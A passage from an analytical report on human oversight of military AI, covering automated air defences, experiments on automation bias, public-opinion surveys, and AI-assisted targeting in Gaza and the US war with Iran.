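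The researchers used public sources, including manufacturers' brochures, defence ministries' publications, think-tank reports and news articles. For each system, they recorded which targeting tasks were automated and how upgrades had changed the system. Where they could, they also recorded how quickly it responds and how many targets it can handle at once. They then studied the Vincennes and Patriot cases and the more recent shootdowns of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 over Tehran in 2020.

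They found that operators had moved from actively controlling these weapons to supervising them, mostly through a series of upgrades. In automatic mode, several short-range systems can reportedly fire about six seconds after detecting a target. Russia's S-400 reportedly takes nine or ten seconds and can engage up to 36 targets at once. At such speeds, requiring the operator to approve each shot can in practice give them only a brief chance to veto it. This remaining job is small but very hard, because operators may watch for hours while nothing goes wrong, then have seconds to notice an error in a process they no longer carry out.

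Bode and Watts argue that this practice created a norm, or shared sense of what is appropriate. As states kept buying, upgrading and using the weapons, a minimal human role came to seem normal. One of their examples is a US law that since 1987 has required an "affirmative human decision" before missile defences use lethal force, though nobody defined the phrase. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for many years, wrote that the military could meet the requirement with little more than "a warm body" at the controls. Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, said that Phalanx and Iron Dome seemed to be within the bounds of meaningful human control.

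Bode (2025) cites her 2023 article on norms that arise from practice and norms that states debate in public. The two kinds of norms can conflict, as when diplomats spend years negotiating a demanding standard while their armed forces get used to a lower one.

The catalogue is better evidence of what the weapons can do than of how crews use them. Bode and Watts call its entries "indicative" and warn that makers may exaggerate. Crews may seldom use a weapon's automatic mode, and the rules for using it are usually secret. Bode and Watts could not establish which mode the crews were using in the 2014 and 2020 disasters. They also make an error about the Vincennes. In one passage they write that its instruments correctly showed the airliner descending, but elsewhere they say the airliner was climbing.

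Their claim that the norm is unspoken is also only partly true of the United States. In 2012 the Pentagon exempted supervised weapons from the senior reviews in Directive 3000.09 if the weapons defend staffed bases or vehicles. It made this decision openly, but decades after the practice began, which fits their argument that practice shapes later rules.

Human control has sometimes increased. After the 2003 accidents, US commanders required Patriot crews to get permission from the air force's controlling authority before firing. Hawley said this requirement "took Patriot out of the fight" against ballistic missiles, because they arrive too quickly. The Defense Science Board also called for more operator control. But Bode and Watts report that trials of new training led to no significant change in how the Army trained crews.

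### Where air defence differs from other targeting

Air defences mostly target fast objects approaching a defended place, so making those decisions in six seconds does not justify deciding that quickly whether to attack a parked truck. An article in War on the Rocks argues that having a person in the loop can make some systems less effective, such as those that ships use to defend themselves at superhuman speed.

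Holding fire can be deadly. In May 1987 the crew of the US frigate Stark watched an Iraqi jet for about an hour without engaging it. The jet hit the ship with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The Navy then changed its rules to give captains in the Gulf clearer authority to fire first, and Rogers was operating under those rules a year later.

Automation has also stopped real attacks. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their defended areas in 2003. The Defense Science Board counted eight confirmed successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. This evidence is stronger than the claims from 1991 because other sensors observed the eight confirmed interceptions.

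Accident cases cannot show how often human supervision fails, because investigators seldom examine cases where a crew correctly dismissed a false alarm. To estimate a failure rate, we would need records of all alarms, including those that operators rejected.

The accidents show which conditions made errors hard to catch, and some of these also occur in other kinds of targeting. The Patriot crew had only a label on a screen and one failed IFF query, with no wider picture of the airspace. Officers who receive a recommended target with only a confidence score are in a similar position, even if they have more time.

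Newer software may make errors harder to explain. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that Aegis and Patriot run on explicit rules that engineers can trace, whereas machine-learning systems learn their own rules from data. The British board was able to examine Patriot's criteria and concluded that they were too broad. If a trained image classifier mistook a farm lorry for a rocket launcher, investigators might have no comparable criteria to examine.

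## Experiments and surveys on trust in machine advice

Experimenters control when a machine gives bad advice, so, unlike accident investigators, they can count how often people follow it. They look for automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to reject a program's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

### West Point cadets and the public

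The closest test of future officers is *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), for which Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin surveyed 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All 702 were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. They practised five times with feedback, then did ten timed rounds. In most rounds they gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The researchers said the advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and described the source as either extensively tested or still in training. Whatever the description, they made the advice right or wrong at random. In the five easier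 rounds, participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

When the AI was wrong in an easier round, cadets switched to its answer about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent. These figures are adjusted for differences in age, sex, practice score, knowledge of AI and trust in AI. Kahn and colleagues also give lower figures, 3.9 and 9 percent, which are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the AI was right.

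The gap between the cadets and the public may be wider than it looks, because people can switch to a wrong answer only if their first answer was right, and the cadets were right more often. During practice, the cadets scored 77 percent and the public 52 percent. If those scores carried over to the timed rounds, the AI's advice led cadets to abandon about one correct answer in nine and the public about one in three.

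But 52 percent is hardly better than guessing between two options, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. So part of the gap may come from the cadets' skill at recognising aircraft. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

Cadets also responded to how well tested the adviser was, changing their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when it had been extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it was still in training. The public changed their answers about equally often in the two cases (11.7 and 11.4 percent). The paper's tables give higher overall switching rates than its text, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but cadets switched less than the public in both.

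Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response to testing as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Trusting a tested system more is sensible, although in this experiment the "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one. Officers who do this depend on the testers being right, which makes the cuts to the Pentagon's testing office more serious.

### Whether training explains the gap

West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and about making decisions under pressure. Kahn and colleagues think this probably helped, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI than the public did and were more sceptical of it. Thirty-three of the 236 cadets answered both quiz questions correctly, compared with 25 of about 9,000 people in the full public survey. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans, while young members of the public agreed by a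 margin of 27 points.

However, neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it predicted which participants would follow wrong advice. This result does not support the idea that lessons about AI protected the cadets from these mistakes, though the sample may have been too small to detect a modest effect.

Other explanations are possible. West Point selects its students, and AI chatbots became common between the two surveys. The cadets' own course director sent them the test, and one of the three researchers works at the academy. A cleaner experiment would train a random half of the cadets and compare them with the rest.

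The figures for the public come from a larger survey by Horowitz and Kahn (2023), *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They gave the aircraft task to about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice.

How often people switched after AI advice depended on their background in AI, a measure that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted rate was 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent for people with some, and 16 percent for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that novices distrust AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot are more balanced.

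The curve fits that account, but it includes every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. A fall from 25 to 16 percent could mean that experienced people made fewer mistakes or that they ignored more good advice. The results for participants who had done badly in practice are better evidence that experience helps. Only about half of the changes they made after AI advice were improvements if they had little AI background, compared with nearly 70 percent if they had the most. If the curve is right, a short introduction to AI could make soldiers rely on it more before they learn when to doubt it.

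### Deferring to a machine that guessed

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how people respond to worthless machine advice. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian.

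After participants gave a first answer, a robot agreed or disagreed with it at random. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had told them that it could be wrong.

| | 135 people in a laboratory | 423 people online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72% | 65% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
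| Correct after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |
| Reversed the decision to fire or hold fire | 62% | 67% |

These people would have done much better if they had ignored the robot. When it happened to agree with them, their confidence rose by about 16 points out of 100, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right. A humanlike body made little difference. Online participants changed their answers 68 percent of the time with an expressive humanoid and 65 percent of the time with a plain machine that displayed its verdict as text.

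Participants had more reason to follow the robot than the results suggest. Nobody told them whether their answers were right, so they had little chance to discover that it was guessing. The online group rated the robots' ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, so it was natural for them to defer. The experiment mainly shows that people assume a machine is competent until they learn otherwise. That assumption is more dangerous with a new system than with one whose error rate they know.

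Participants in the aircraft test deferred to the robot much less often, probably because they could check the wings and tail against a guide. In the missile test, the symbol had disappeared, so people could check the robot's opinion only against a fading memory. An officer who can call up a second camera is in a situation closer to the aircraft test. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real targeting.

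People do not seem to defer to machines much more than to other people. Cadets in the aircraft test changed their answers in 6.5 percent of rounds after AI advice and in 6.1 percent after advice from a human analyst. In the nine-country version, people changed their answers most often after advice from a well-tested human. Replacing the software with an analyst would therefore not stop officers from deferring, although an analyst could not produce 10,000 recommendations a day.

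### Three months with a robot adviser

Most of these experiments lasted minutes. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 US military cadets who spent three months working with an assistant in a simulated command centre. The assistant was a robot for 41 cadets and a human for the other 21. The assistant gathered intelligence, checked targets and analysed threats.

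At the end, the cadets had to choose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. The five options ranged from losing all the soldiers, with about six million deaths, to losing all the civilians, with about four million. The assistant first recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot assistant changed their answers, as did 10 of the 21 with a human assistant. The same assistant then recommended minimising civilian deaths, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answers changed them again. About half of the 30 returned to their original answers.

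Several cadets wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, yet those advised by a robot were swayed as often as those advised by a human. Few said they were just following the assistant. Most gave their own reasons, such as the number of lives saved or soldiers' duty to bear the risks of war. An investigator who asked these cadets to explain their decisions would hear a considered argument, even where the advice had prompted it.

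The dilemma had no right answer, so the study measures influence and cannot show whether the advice made decisions better or worse. The study also had no group that answered three times without advice, and some people change their minds just because someone asks again. Every cadet had worked with the assistant for three months, so we cannot tell whether familiarity made the advice more persuasive.

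These experiments also provide little evidence about time pressure. In the aircraft test, the harder rounds always came last and seem to have combined a shorter time limit (7 seconds instead of 10) with a hidden feature. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers about three percentage points more often in those rounds, but the time limit, the hidden feature or fatigue could each be the cause.

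Explanations of an AI system's advice may not help as much as designers hope. Kahn and colleagues report that a 2025 review of automation bias research by Romeo and Conti found that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. Prompting users to check the advice independently worked better.

### Rejecting good advice

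An officer who rejects correct advice can do as much harm as one who accepts wrong advice. If software correctly identifies a farm truck and the officer orders a strike anyway, the driver dies. If it correctly identifies a rocket launcher and the officer dismisses the identification, the rockets may hit a town.

Kahn and colleagues illustrate this with the Vincennes. They write that the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and the crew rejected the result. In fact, Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, but the crew did disregard correct altitude data, so the case still partly supports their point.

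Their figures on this error are hard to use. They report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of the easier rounds, and conclude that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to take good advice. The public figure is based on 1,592 rounds, which is roughly the number of easier rounds in which 702 people would have received any AI advice, correct or not. The advice should have been correct in about 796 of those rounds. The 718 rejections attributed to the public would then be 90 percent of the rounds with correct advice, not 45 percent.

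That is implausible unless the count includes people who were already right, received matching advice from the AI and kept their answer. We therefore cannot tell from these figures how often either group rejected good advice.

The same problem affects the figures for bad advice. A cadet who independently made the same mistake as the AI had no answer to switch, so would not count as biased. In real targeting, a shared mistake may be the most dangerous kind, because the officer's judgment and the software's output seem to confirm each other.

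### How a reviewer can add nothing

Suppose software recommends strikes on 1,000 trucks, of which 900 are rocket launchers and 100 are farm lorries. The table compares a reviewer who approves every strike with three reviewers who each reject 100. A decision is correct if the reviewer approves a strike on a launcher or rejects a strike on a lorry.

| Reviewer | Lorries rejected | Launchers rejected | Correct decisions | Lorries as a share of approved strikes |
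|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 900 | 10% |
| Makes no mistakes | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 0% |
| Is right about half the rejections | 50 | 50 | 900 | 5.6% |
| Rejects at random | 10 | 90 | 820 | 10% |

The last three reviewers have identical rejection rates, but the one who rejects at random makes fewer correct decisions than the software would alone, and the strikes that go ahead are just as likely to hit a lorry as they would be without review. An auditor who knew that the software was wrong 10 percent of the time might still be pleased to see reviewers reject 10 percent of its recommendations.

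The reviewer who is right about half the rejections makes 900 correct decisions, the same number as with no review. This reviewer still prevents 50 strikes on lorries, but also lets 50 launchers go. A government may well want to make that trade. It could also get more caution by setting the software to recommend a strike only when the evidence is stronger.

Review improves accuracy only when the reviewer rejects more bad recommendations than good ones, and this gets harder as the software improves. If the software labels 1,000 trucks as launchers and only 20 are actually lorries, a reviewer who catches half of the lorries, but is slightly too suspicious and wrongly rejects more than 10 of the 980 launchers, will make the results less accurate than the software's alone.

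A reviewer can also add nothing by deferring to the software. Suppose an officer and the software are each right 70 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently. They will disagree in 42 percent of cases. If the officer always defers, the final decisions will be right 70 percent of the time, the same as if the software had decided alone. The record would still show that the officer had assessed every target before seeing the software's answer.

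Always overruling the software also gives 70 percent accuracy. The second opinion helps only if a disagreement makes someone look again. If checking a second camera settled nine out of ten disputed cases correctly, accuracy would rise to about 87 percent. The people in the missile experiment could not look again, and most dropped their own answer.

### What the public approves of

For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,000 members of the public in each of nine countries between late January and early March 2026. Respondents rated six uses of military AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"), with 4 as the midpoint. The table gives the average ratings for four of the six.

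| | Analyse satellite images | Identify targets for air strikes | Suggest attacks during combat | Destroy enemy units without human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.28 | 5.06 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.41 | 5.40 | 4.98 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.22 | 5.12 | 4.87 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.65 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.93 | 4.42 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.31 |
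| Finland | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.58 | 4.22 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 |
| Britain | 5.08 | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 |

Support is lower for lethal uses than for non-lethal ones in every country, and lowest when a weapon destroys its targets without human intervention. Automation reduces support much less when the use is non-lethal. Germans, for example, rated drones that jam enemy communications at 4.91, close to their ratings for software that only gives advice. Britain is the only country where average support for the fully autonomous weapon falls below the midpoint of the scale. British ministers are considering whether to make human approval of strikes optional.

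Countries differ most over autonomous attack. In Britain, support for it is 1.19 points lower than support for satellite analysis, but in Taiwan the gap is only 0.34 points. Still, only about 5 percent of the variation in overall support is between countries, and most is between people in the same country.

The comparison is also approximate, because people in different countries may use the scale differently. In France 28.5 percent of respondents said they could not judge any of the six uses, compared with 6.6 percent in China.

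The strongest predictor of support was a belief that AI benefits society, followed by hawkish views on military force. People who thought AI was risky were slightly more supportive of military AI, perhaps because they did not want only rivals to have it. Moral objections to machines that kill were linked to lower support for the fully autonomous weapon, but hardly affected overall support for the six uses.

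Wording probably matters a lot. Americans gave an average of 6.05 out of 7 to the statement that machines should never decide over life and death without human control, but 4.31 to a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention, so many people must have at least slightly favoured both. They may not have noticed the conflict, or they may think that people control a weapon if they decide when to switch it on. The survey also called the weapon a "defence system", and people might have been less favourable to one that hunts for targets in enemy territory.

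### Approval and behaviour

The survey measures what respondents find acceptable, and none of them had to check a target. Someone who approves of AI that identifies targets for air strikes may imagine an officer carefully studying each one. The question did not mention how long the officer has or how many recommendations arrive each day. Public opinion therefore puts more pressure on governments to keep a person involved than to make sure that person can check targets properly.

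Attitudes are also a poor guide to what operators do. In the aircraft test, trust in AI did not predict who would follow its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite surveys of US military personnel by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, which found that some groups trusted AI in theory but held conservative views about how to use and supervise it. Those views may not show how personnel would act, since the cadets who distrusted a robot's morals had similar views, and the robot still swayed its group as often as a human adviser did.

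### What volunteers do not face

The volunteers in these experiments were not in danger and lost nothing by rejecting a correct warning, whereas a ship's captain who rejects one may lose the crew. Danger might make an officer accept any warning that could be real, or cling to a first impression, as the operator on the Vincennes apparently did.

Volunteers also have no commander. An officer who overrules the software may have to explain the decision to a superior, while one who accepts its recommendation may not have to. Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures could require soldiers to trust a system more than it deserves. That mistake would come from the people who wrote the procedures, so testing individuals would not reveal it. The researchers suggest experiments with whole teams.

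Habituation is probably the largest gap in these studies. The cadets' survey took about 12 minutes, and the advice was wrong half the time. An officer might work for months with software that is right 98 times out of 100. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied, so short experiments with unreliable advice may understate how many of the software's errors officers will miss once they are used to reliable software.

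In other ways the experiments may be too pessimistic, because the volunteers lacked advantages that officers may have. Officers can often ask a colleague, check a second source or wait, and they may know where their system tends to fail.

For these reasons, the results cannot replace the invented catch rates in the earlier example of the hurried headquarters. An armed force could measure its own rates by inserting known errors into its officers' ordinary work and counting how many they caught.

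## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

Israel in Gaza and the United States in Iran have used software to find or prepare thousands of targets, while people kept the authority to approve strikes. Both cases involve decision-support systems, which Directive 3000.09 does not cover because they do not fire weapons. The main dispute is over how much officers could check before approving a strike. Neither military has published its approval logs, so the evidence comes from anonymous testimony, official statements, leaked findings and investigations of particular strikes.

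### How Gospel and Lavender reportedly work

Reports on Israel's war in Gaza, which began after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, describe three main targeting programs. The Conversation summarises them from investigations by +972, an Israeli magazine. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes as targets buildings and other facilities that militants may be using. One former intelligence officer described it as "a mass assassination factory". Lavender marks people as suspected militants. Where's Daddy? monitors the people Lavender has marked and alerts the military when they return home, often to their families.

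According to the testimony, a strike on a suspected junior member of Hamas went roughly as follows. Lavender marked him, and an officer looked briefly at the entry. The Where's Daddy? system then sent an alert when he went home. Officers could order a strike on the house if they expected it to kill no more civilians than the army allowed for someone of his rank.

Six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets gave the testimony on Lavender, according to the text reposted by Progressive Hub. They spoke to the journalist Yuval Abraham for an investigation that +972 and its sister publication Local Call published in April 2024. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that the Guardian also spoke to these sources, so its reporting does not add new witnesses.

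In the passage that Longreads (2024) reprinted, the officers said that early in the war the army gave sweeping approval for using Lavender's lists, without requiring anyone to examine the raw intelligence or check thoroughly why the software had chosen a person. One officer said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target, just to make sure the target was male. Another said of the people they bombed, "We didn't go through them one by one".

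UPI (2024), citing the Guardian, reported that Lavender had identified 37,000 alleged Hamas targets. Abraham's sources put its error rate at about 10 percent and said the army knew this when it approved wide use of the lists. If that rate held throughout, Lavender had marked about 3,700 people by mistake. At 20 seconds per person, one officer could review the whole list in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

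The check was weak as well as short. Confirming that a target is male exposes an error only if the software has marked a woman or a girl. If the software has misidentified a man, the check would miss the error even if the officer spent five minutes on it.

The 37,000 are people whom Lavender marked, and the number whom the army then attacked is not public. Officers who object to a war may also be more willing to talk to a critical magazine. But some of them described strikes they had taken part in, which gives them little reason to exaggerate. Their account also fits *The Human–Machine Team*, a book whose pseudonymous author turned out to head an important Israeli intelligence unit. He complained of a "human bottleneck" in both locating and approving targets, though the book does not show what his colleagues did about it.

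### Israel's denial and stated procedure

The Israel Defense Forces rejected this account in a written response to the Guardian, denying that it uses AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict who might be one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack.

In its response, the IDF also says that analysts must examine each proposed target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and any further restrictions in IDF directives. For each strike, the army must weigh the expected military advantage against the expected harm to civilians. The IDF says that it does not make these assessments "categorically", and that it does not strike when the expected harm is excessive. Commanders judge whether harm would be excessive from the information they have before the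 strike, so a bad outcome alone does not prove that the decision was wrong.

The IDF says that before a strike it reviews the target and chooses a munition to suit the building, its surroundings and any civilians or important infrastructure nearby. It defends its use of unguided bombs by saying that the aircraft calculates a precise release point, and adds that a clear majority of its munitions were precision-guided. It also says that its legal policy did not change during the war, that Hamas hides its operatives and weapons among civilians, and that it investigates exceptional incidents. It "outright rejects" the claim that it had any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

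Part of this disagreement is about words, since people might call a program that combines intelligence and marks likely militants either an AI system or a database. The response also gives no approval time, rejection rate or number of staff, so it does not directly contradict the 20-second figure. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

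Two contradictions are harder to reconcile. The IDF says analysts had to verify each target independently, while the officers say nobody required a thorough check. The IDF also says it assessed the civilian harm from each strike individually, while the officers describe standard allowances. Both accounts of target verification could be true if the written directive required a check but commanders let officers skip it.

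Later work in 2024 did not settle the dispute. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by Israel relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, which could lead forces to mistake civilians for military targets. An analyst at the London defence institute RUSI had at first argued that Gospel played a limited role in targeting. In *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, he wrote that the reports on Lavender had challenged many assumptions, and that the evidence pointed to AI being used more for speed than for accuracy. He added that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them.

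### Software errors and the deaths that rules allowed

Misidentifying a target is only one way a strike can kill civilians. The officers said that the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a low-level member of Hamas and as many as 100 for a commander, according to Nordot. People set those limits, and even a program that made no mistakes would not have protected the family of a correctly identified fighter.

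A hypothetical example separates the two effects. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes, each on one marked person at home. Ten percent of the marked people are civilians, and each strike also kills an average of five bystanders, well below the reported allowance.

| | Civilians marked by mistake | Bystanders killed | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 100 | 5,000 | 5,100 |
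| Software makes no mistakes | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| One bystander killed per strike | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Only 200 strikes | 20 | 1,000 | 1,020 |

Perfect identification would prevent only about 2 percent of the civilian deaths in this example, and a stricter limit on bystander deaths would prevent far more. But the software also matters because it affects the number of strikes. An army that permits 15 civilian deaths for a junior fighter does less damage if its analysts can find only a few junior fighters a day. The Where's Daddy? software may also raise the number of bystanders, since it alerts officers when a man is at home with his family. The reported harm in Gaza therefore probably depended on the combination of long target lists and permissive rules, and nobody can tell how much each contributed without the strike records.

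In this example, a review long enough to catch every wrong mark would have saved 100 marked civilians and the 500 people who died with them, or 600 of the 5,100 deaths. Under the same rules on bystanders, careful officers would still have approved the strikes that caused the other 4,500.

### Maven and the pace of the war with Iran

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to detect, tag and track objects in pictures from drones and satellites. In the Iran war, the Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir, combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other information into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified which unit was best placed to hit a target and generated options for the attack, including the approach and the munitions. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described these functions at a Palantir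 conference in March 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Maven can suggest possible targets and help staff rank them. Planners click, drag and drop items in a single program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. The system also uses language models such as Claude, made by Anthropic, which was then in a public dispute with the Pentagon. Claude scans and summarises documents. An officer who reads only the summary could miss a detail in the original that would rule out a target.

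In a memorandum of 9 March 2026, nine days after the war began, deputy defence secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a "program of record". That status gives a system its own line in the defence budget and a place in the five-year spending plan. Feinberg wanted the change complete by the end of September. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had already raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract from $480 million to nearly $1.3 billion.

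Maven's new status as a program of record could strengthen oversight. It will allow rigorous testing standards and clear lines of accountability, according to the memorandum reported by Bloomberg (2026). Emelia Probasco, the Georgetown researcher who studied Maven's use by the 18th Airborne Corps, told DefenseScoop that users had no formalised training because Maven was not yet a program of record. US forces therefore relied on Maven in a major war before the Pentagon had a full training programme in place. A former senior defence official was concerned that Maven could move from proposing targets for people to review to carrying out the targeting itself, though the memorandum does not announce such a change.

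US and Israeli forces attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total at 13,000 in a month, an average of about 430 a day, which is less than half the pace of the first day. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, says that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes. "Supported" could mean anything from choosing the target to showing its position on a map.

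Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command and ran the campaign, said in March that "a variety of advanced AI tools" helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that he also insisted that people approved strikes, but it is weak evidence for his exact words.

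Former officials told Albergotti that, under the normal review process, Central Command keeps a list of fixed targets that analysts have compiled over decades and that military lawyers scrutinise. Reviewers then check each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. But Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review intelligence is "exceedingly small".

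These accounts may describe different targets. A missile base can be on a target list for years, but reviewers may have only minutes to assess a launcher on a lorry. The time for each target also depends on the number of reviewers, which is secret. If 50 reviewers had each worked 12 hours on the first 1,000 targets, they would have had 36 minutes per target, while five would have had less than four.

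### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile hit Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, a city in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults dead, according to KEYT.

The United States has not formally accepted responsibility for the strike on the school, but most of the evidence points to a US attack. A US military investigation preliminarily concluded that the United States was responsible, and found that the targeting data were out of date, according to a New York Times report cited in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck. Cooper told Congress in May that the attack "correlated" with a US strike. In September a UN fact-finding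 mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the attack and had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target (Lotz, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*, 2026). US officials did not answer the mission's requests for information.

The error seems to have started long before the war. Intelligence staff had listed the site as part of a Revolutionary Guard base. The school later got its own walls and a separate entrance, and satellite pictures showed both. It also appeared in Iranian business listings. The Decoder, citing American press reports, says that an analyst's note identifying the school was missed and that military databases did not share information. Reviewers who looked at the site a day before the strike would have had little reason to doubt that it was part of the base unless they compared new pictures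 with old ones.

AI's role is still unclear. Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, blame human analysts and old data. They say the Pentagon uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, whereas this target was fixed. O'Connor cites media reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and an over-reliance on AI. Both accounts could be partly right. People may have entered the wrong label years ago, and officers may then have trusted it because it appeared in a modern system, though no published finding supports this.

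Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* cites a Washington Post report that analysts added hundreds of locations to the potential target lists in the weeks before the attack, which left reviewers with much more to check. If software helped lengthen those lists, it could have contributed to the error even if it never processed a picture of the school. The report does not establish that software played this role, or that the school was among the new entries.

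A US general from outside Central Command has examined the strike and may have answered some of these questions. The general submitted a first version of the report in April 2026, and Central Command has held it since, according to members of Congress cited by Egypt Independent. An official told KEYT that the report was delayed because the failures went back years and had several layers, so they needed further investigation. The Pentagon had not released the findings by late November. Amnesty International UK wants the investigation to cover how the military may have used AI to gather intelligence, choose the target and take precautions.

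As in Gaza, policy may have mattered as much as software. In 2022 the Pentagon began a programme that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, and the Trump administration ended it in 2025. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the administration also let lower-ranking commanders authorise lethal force and widened the categories of target. Current and former officials told Allam that the abandoned policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian deaths. They cannot know whether a civilian map would have included this particular school, but the programme was meant to identify places like schools.

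The US military has been more open about AI's role in an earlier case. After US air strikes in Iraq in early 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said machine-learning algorithms from Project Maven had helped identify the targets. Airwars, which tracks civilian deaths in war, says reports put the civilian toll at up to three and that the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty. These accounts document the use of AI and harm to a civilian, but not a link between them. For example, the civilian may have been standing beside a rocket launcher that the algorithm had identified correctly.

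### Five measures applied to both campaigns

The table shows what is known about each campaign on the five measures of oversight. "Documented" means a named official has described the practice, "alleged" means the claim rests on anonymous testimony or an outsider's judgement, and "unknown" means there is no usable public evidence.

| Measure | Israel in Gaza | United States in Iran |
|---|---|---|
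| Who starts an action | Alleged: software marks people and sends an alert when they are home | Documented: software generates options for attack; how often it also proposes the target is unknown |
| Time spent per decision | Alleged: about 20 seconds | Alleged: "exceedingly small" |
| Share of recommendations overruled | Alleged: officers often acted as a "rubber stamp", with no figures | Unknown |
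| Targets or weapons per person | Unknown: 37,000 people marked, number of reviewers secret | Unknown: 13,000 targets in a month, number of reviewers secret |
| Ability to cancel after launch | Unknown | Unknown |

The case against Israel over Gaza is stronger than the case about the Iran campaign, because people who reviewed targets for Israel described both how long they spent and what they looked for. The comparable claim about Iran comes from an outside expert, and former officials describe a slower review for at least some targets. The fact that both campaigns used AI and moved fast does not justify applying the 20-second figure from Gaza to Iran.

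Neither column alone proves a decline, because that would require figures from earlier wars, and few exist. The officers' statement that the army gave "sweeping approval" early in the war suggests a change, since someone had to relax a rule or decide not to impose one. For the United States, the clearest documented change is in policy on civilian harm, and it did not depend on AI.

### Whether the tools improved accuracy or freed time

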